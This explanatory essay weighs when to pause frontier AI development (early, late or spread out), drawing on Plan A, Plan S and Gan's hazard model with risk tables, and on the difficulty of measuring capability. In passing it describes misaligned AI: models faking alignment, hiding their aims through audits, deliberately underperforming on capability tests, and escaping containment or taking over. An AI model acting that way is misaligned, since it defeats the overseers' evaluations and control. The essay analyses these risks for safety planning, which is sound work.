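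The choice of capability level is hardest for projects with little time, because they can't spread it across several levels as a ten-year project can. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political support they need and how much time they provide. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. (The AI Futures Project later used the same name for a scenario that Greenblatt co-wrote.) In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, and would aim for a quick and possibly "janky" handover of the work to AI.

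### The case for saving time until late

Grace lists an argument for stopping just short of dangerous AI, which she attributes to other people. In a related version, early delay does no harm but gains little, because safety work done long in advance is useless.

Extra time late in development lets researchers work on the dangerous system itself. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a procedure in which researchers audit a system several times while building it. If they find a warning sign, such as the model only pretending to be aligned, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and try again. They continue until the system appears well aligned, or until it keeps failing in the same way and they have to change plans. If each round took six weeks, a developer with three months would get two attempts and one with a year would get eight.

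Capable AI could also do much of the research. Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers could solve it in a few years if they thought 100 times as fast as people and were honestly trying to help.

Plan A combines a slow increase in capability with a long pause at top-expert level. Astral Codex Ten explains that it pauses there, rather than higher, because AI at this level is close enough to today's systems that today's alignment methods might still mostly work. Stronger AI would be better at scheming and would have more options that nobody had trained it to handle. The plan also relies on containing AI that researchers do not yet trust, which should be possible at this level but not with superintelligence. Researchers would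 first use the AI to make itself more trustworthy, then let it work on alignment in earnest. In the best case, it would help them replace today's AI with a kind whose safety they could prove. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

Developers with less time might also prefer to stop late. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses pausing at a level it calls Min-H to gain more time to make the handover to AI safe. It concedes that if containment methods fail before that level, continuing to Min-H probably brings a substantial risk of AI takeover. A more cautious developer would pause when it might not be able to control any smarter AI. The roadmap still says that, under Plan C, accepting some risk of losing control earlier probably minimises the total risk.

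### The case for stopping early

In Carlsmith's model, the best time for a late pause is at the top of the safety range, just before AI becomes too capable to build safely, but nobody knows where that point is. Scher and colleagues would therefore halt now and keep the systems that already exist. They think humanity could probably survive the other disasters AI might cause, but not AI that could permanently take power from people. A developer can restart after stopping too early but may be unable to recover from stopping too late.

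Direct study may also reveal less than supporters hope. Kokotajlo himself points out that a smart, misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its aims, behaving well during every audit, until it no longer needs to. Researchers would also have to rely on AI for research they could not reliably check.

Some research doesn't need strong models. If Soares is right that alignment contains problems that take 25 years of thought, researchers should start on them as soon as possible. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A says computing power is basically useless for this kind of theoretical work and will probably remain so for decades. An early halt would give theorists the same time as a late one, with less danger in the meantime.

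Another commenter would use an early delay of several decades to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide whether to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that this could reach most people within 30 years, or even 60. He expects more from improvements such as better public reasoning, lie detectors that anyone can inspect, and monitoring that protects privacy. Governments could develop all of these without stronger AI, but nobody has shown how much they would reduce the risk.

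Lifland compared Plan A with Plan S, which would begin with a halt of several years. He thinks the halt's main advantage is simplicity. Under Plan A, governments have to keep judging how fast developers can safely go, and one misjudgement could cause a catastrophe. Plan S would postpone these judgements until the halt ended, giving governments more time to prepare for them.

He still prefers Plan A because the agreement might fail. If it collapsed after three years of Plan A, improved AI would already have done a lot of alignment research. After three years of Plan S, the world would have gained time, but AI would have done much less useful work. Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that an agreement collapses or loses most of its effect within five years. He attributes roughly half of this to outright collapse, which is close to the 21% implied by the six arms control treaties.

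The same estimate also weakens the case for saving the extra time until late. If the risk stayed constant, the agreement would have about a 57% chance of surviving to its sixth year, when Plan A's pause would begin, and about a 36% chance of lasting until the pause ended five years later. Lifland expects better AI to help stabilise the agreement, which would raise these figures, but he isn't confident. He thinks Plan S might be better if agreements were very unlikely to fail. The AI Futures Project also says Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

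However, an early halt can't last forever. The risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, grows over time, and safe AI might help prevent them. Astral Codex Ten therefore supports a delay of decades but not centuries. Lifland would aim to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years even if the agreement to halt were secure.

### The case for slow, steady progress

Spreading the delay evenly across capability levels lets researchers learn from each generation of AI before the next one arrives. It also means they will spend some extra time near the most dangerous level, even if they misjudge which level that is. Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps restart a training run with a different design. A project that reserved all its extra time for one late pause would have none for the earlier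 problems.

Slow progress also helps people outside the laboratories. According to Axios, Plan A is meant to ease problems other than loss of control, including mass job losses, concentrated power and governments having too little time to make policy. A year's pause at a single capability level would relieve the pressure on officials for that year, but afterward they would have to make policy as hurriedly as before.

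Spreading the extra time out gives no capability level much of it. If a developer spread twelve extra months over an 18-month climb, each stage would take two thirds longer. A stage that would have lasted three weeks would last five, which is too short for many of the experiments that extra time late in the climb is supposed to allow.

### Two sources of danger

The takeoff model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a risk calculation that makes the choice more precise. A *hazard* is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year.

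The model has two hazards. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates for as long as the system exists. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard = (*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

*h* is the state hazard at the current level, *k* is the danger of each unit of progress, *v* is the speed of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause sets *v* to zero, which leaves only the state hazard, and that falls as *S* grows. At the normal rate of safety research, one year adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the danger at every later level by e^(−1.03), or 0.36, a reduction of almost two thirds.

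At full speed, the climb to top-expert-level AI takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The total hazard is split equally between the two sources, and three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and both splits are Gan's assumptions, so none of these figures is evidence that the late stages are this dangerous.

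It might seem to follow that the extra time should also come late. But the equations give the opposite answer for a single developer with twelve extra months, if safety research is equally productive at every level:

| Where the extra twelve months go | Chance of catastrophe by top-expert level |
|---|---|
| No extra time | 75% |
| All at the start, just before AI speeds up AI research | 40% |
| Spread evenly over the climb | 54% |
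| All at the halfway level, reached in month 15 | 67% |
| All just below top-expert level | More than 99% |

Gan took the 40% from the AI Futures Project's estimate for a system of outside safety assessments and used it to set the amount of protection that research provides. The last three rows follow from the same equations and leave out rivals and any chips that accumulate during the delay.

A pause is worth most early because what researchers learn from it protects every later stage, and because waiting is safer when the system is weak. The state hazard is only about 0.2% a month at the start of the climb, compared with 5% at the halfway level. Neither reason depends on the exact numbers. A year's pause with today's models, before the climb begins, would do about as well as one at the start, but only if researchers could learn just as much from today's models, which is doubtful.

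The risk in the last row is so high because a developer that raced to top-expert level would have had little time to learn how to handle such a system safely, so its state hazard on arrival would be about 45% a month. Plan A would take about six years to get there. In the model, six years of safety research at the normal rate would reduce the hazard on arrival to about 0.6% a month, and a five-year pause at top-expert level would carry a total risk of about 6%. On these assumptions, such a pause is reasonable only for developers who have already spent a lot of time on safety.

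The table also stops at top-expert level, so it leaves out the main purpose of Plan A's pause, preparing for superintelligence. A late pause that looks bad in this calculation could still be worth its risk if it prevented a greater danger afterwards.

### How much more productive late research would have to be

Supporters of a late pause would reject the assumption of equal productivity, because they argue that researchers learn more when they can study capable systems and use their help. Under the equations, a year at the halfway level would match the 40% risk of an early pause if safety research were about four times as productive during that year. If it were ten times as productive, the risk would fall to about 34%, and the late pause would be better.

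Containment matters almost as much. If it removed all the danger of waiting at the halfway level, research would need to be nearly twice as productive for the late pause to match the early one.

Whether AI can make safety research four times as productive depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence. If a hundred times as much labour made research only 3.3 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts when 30% of the work is sequential, the early pause would be slightly better. If it made research 32 times faster, as the assumption that speed grows as the ¾ power of labour implies, the late pause would be much better. The extra speed helps only if people can trust the research's conclusions.

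### What changes when two countries are racing

Gan also adds a rival country that is six months behind and does safety research at half the leader's usual rate. The result then depends on whether the danger from both countries ends when one of them reaches top-expert-level AI. It might end, for example, because that country uses its AI to defend against the other's. Otherwise, the country that is behind keeps advancing toward that level, and its progress remains dangerous.

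| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone goes slowly throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone uses older models for its research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader alone keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
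| Both pause for 24 months at the start | 7% | 79% |

A mutual pause of 12 months lowers the risk from 80% to 27% if the first arrival ends the danger. A pause by the leader alone lowers it almost as much, to 29%, but the leader can't pause any longer without being overtaken. If both countries pause, they can extend the pause to 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7%, or to 36 months, which lowers it to 2.3%.

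The 7% becomes 79% if both countries finish the climb, even with the same pause. The model includes no mechanism by which a first arrival would end the danger from the other country. If it wouldn't, the rival's safety research matters much more. For example, with a 12-month pause by the leader alone, the risk falls from 94% to 62% if the rival's safety research is as productive as the leader's.

The ceiling and the use of older models, the two policies that do worst under the first assumption, both mostly delay the later stages of capability growth. For a leader with no rival, the ceiling would lower the risk from 75% to 65%, and using older models would lower it to 68%. With a rival racing, these policies let it catch up when both countries have very capable systems, so two dangerous programmes exist at once. This is a good reason to avoid a late slowdown that the rival doesn't join. It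 is a weaker argument against a late pause by both countries, which would stop the rival too.

Timing alone doesn't explain the differences in the table, because the policies also give different amounts of compute to safety research. The slow policy, for instance, raises safety research's share of compute from 5% to 25%. It does worse than the early pause if the first arrival ends the danger, but better if both countries finish.

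A longer takeoff also weakens the case for pausing immediately. When Gan stretches the full-speed climb from 18 months to 36, the best time for the leader to pause alone moves from the start to month 14.8, and the risk with that pause rises from 29% to 49%. Under the slower climb, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 26% risk instead of 7%, even if the first arrival ends the danger.

All these percentages follow from assumptions, because nobody has observed a state or step hazard or measured how much danger a year of safety research removes. The model can show which assumptions favour extra time early or late, but a government should not choose a pause because the model puts its risk at 7%.

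In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt his Plan A, and calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. His estimate is less optimistic than the one Gan's model gives for a 36-month mutual pause. It is also a judgement, and it may include disasters that Gan leaves out. But in Gan's equations every additional year of research removes most of the remaining danger, whereas in reality some failures might stay hidden however long researchers look.

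### Whether anyone can tell when the level has arrived

Stopping at a chosen capability level requires a way to measure capability. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. By July 2026, Kokotajlo considered METR's benchmark saturated, meaning the best models were too good for it to measure. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

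METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 25 times its lowest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months. A factor of 25 is more than four and a half doublings, so the uncertainty about this one model equals about 18 months of progress at that rate, which is as long as Gan's entire climb.

Longer tasks would help, but they take longer to create and run. They also wouldn't settle whether AI had reached top-expert level, because METR's tasks are mainly about software and the definition covers every field. AI will probably reach expert level in some fields years before others. If a project waited until AI matched the best people even in its weakest field, the same system might already be far better than the best hackers or AI researchers. A limit based on the most dangerous skills would be safer than one based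 on the average or the weakest. A model that knew what the tests were for might also deliberately do badly on them, leading developers to pass the limit without knowing it.

Developers would also have very little time to react near the top of the capability scale. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed covers about 1% of the scale in the first month and 25% in the last. If tests took a month to run and interpret, the developer could begin testing a system three quarters of the way up the scale and have top-expert-level AI by the time the results arrived.

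*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single project define in advance the risk thresholds at which it must halt, and that technical staff as well as leaders be able to start an emergency pause. The project would also have to report to its overseers at regular intervals, and whenever its use of computing power passed set limits or it detected worrying capabilities. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but a limit on it would have to fall as algorithms improved. Letting staff call a pause would help if they noticed a danger that the tests had missed, but not if a model had hidden the danger from them too.

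A project can also leave a margin for error. If it was running at full speed and might recognise top-expert level up to three months late, it would have to stop in month 15 of Gan's climb, much earlier than planned and only halfway up the scale. Researchers would then have weaker systems to study and less help from AI. A developer that slowed to a tenth of its speed before reaching top-expert level could be a month late and overshoot by only about 3% of the scale, so it could safely get much closer to that level before stopping.
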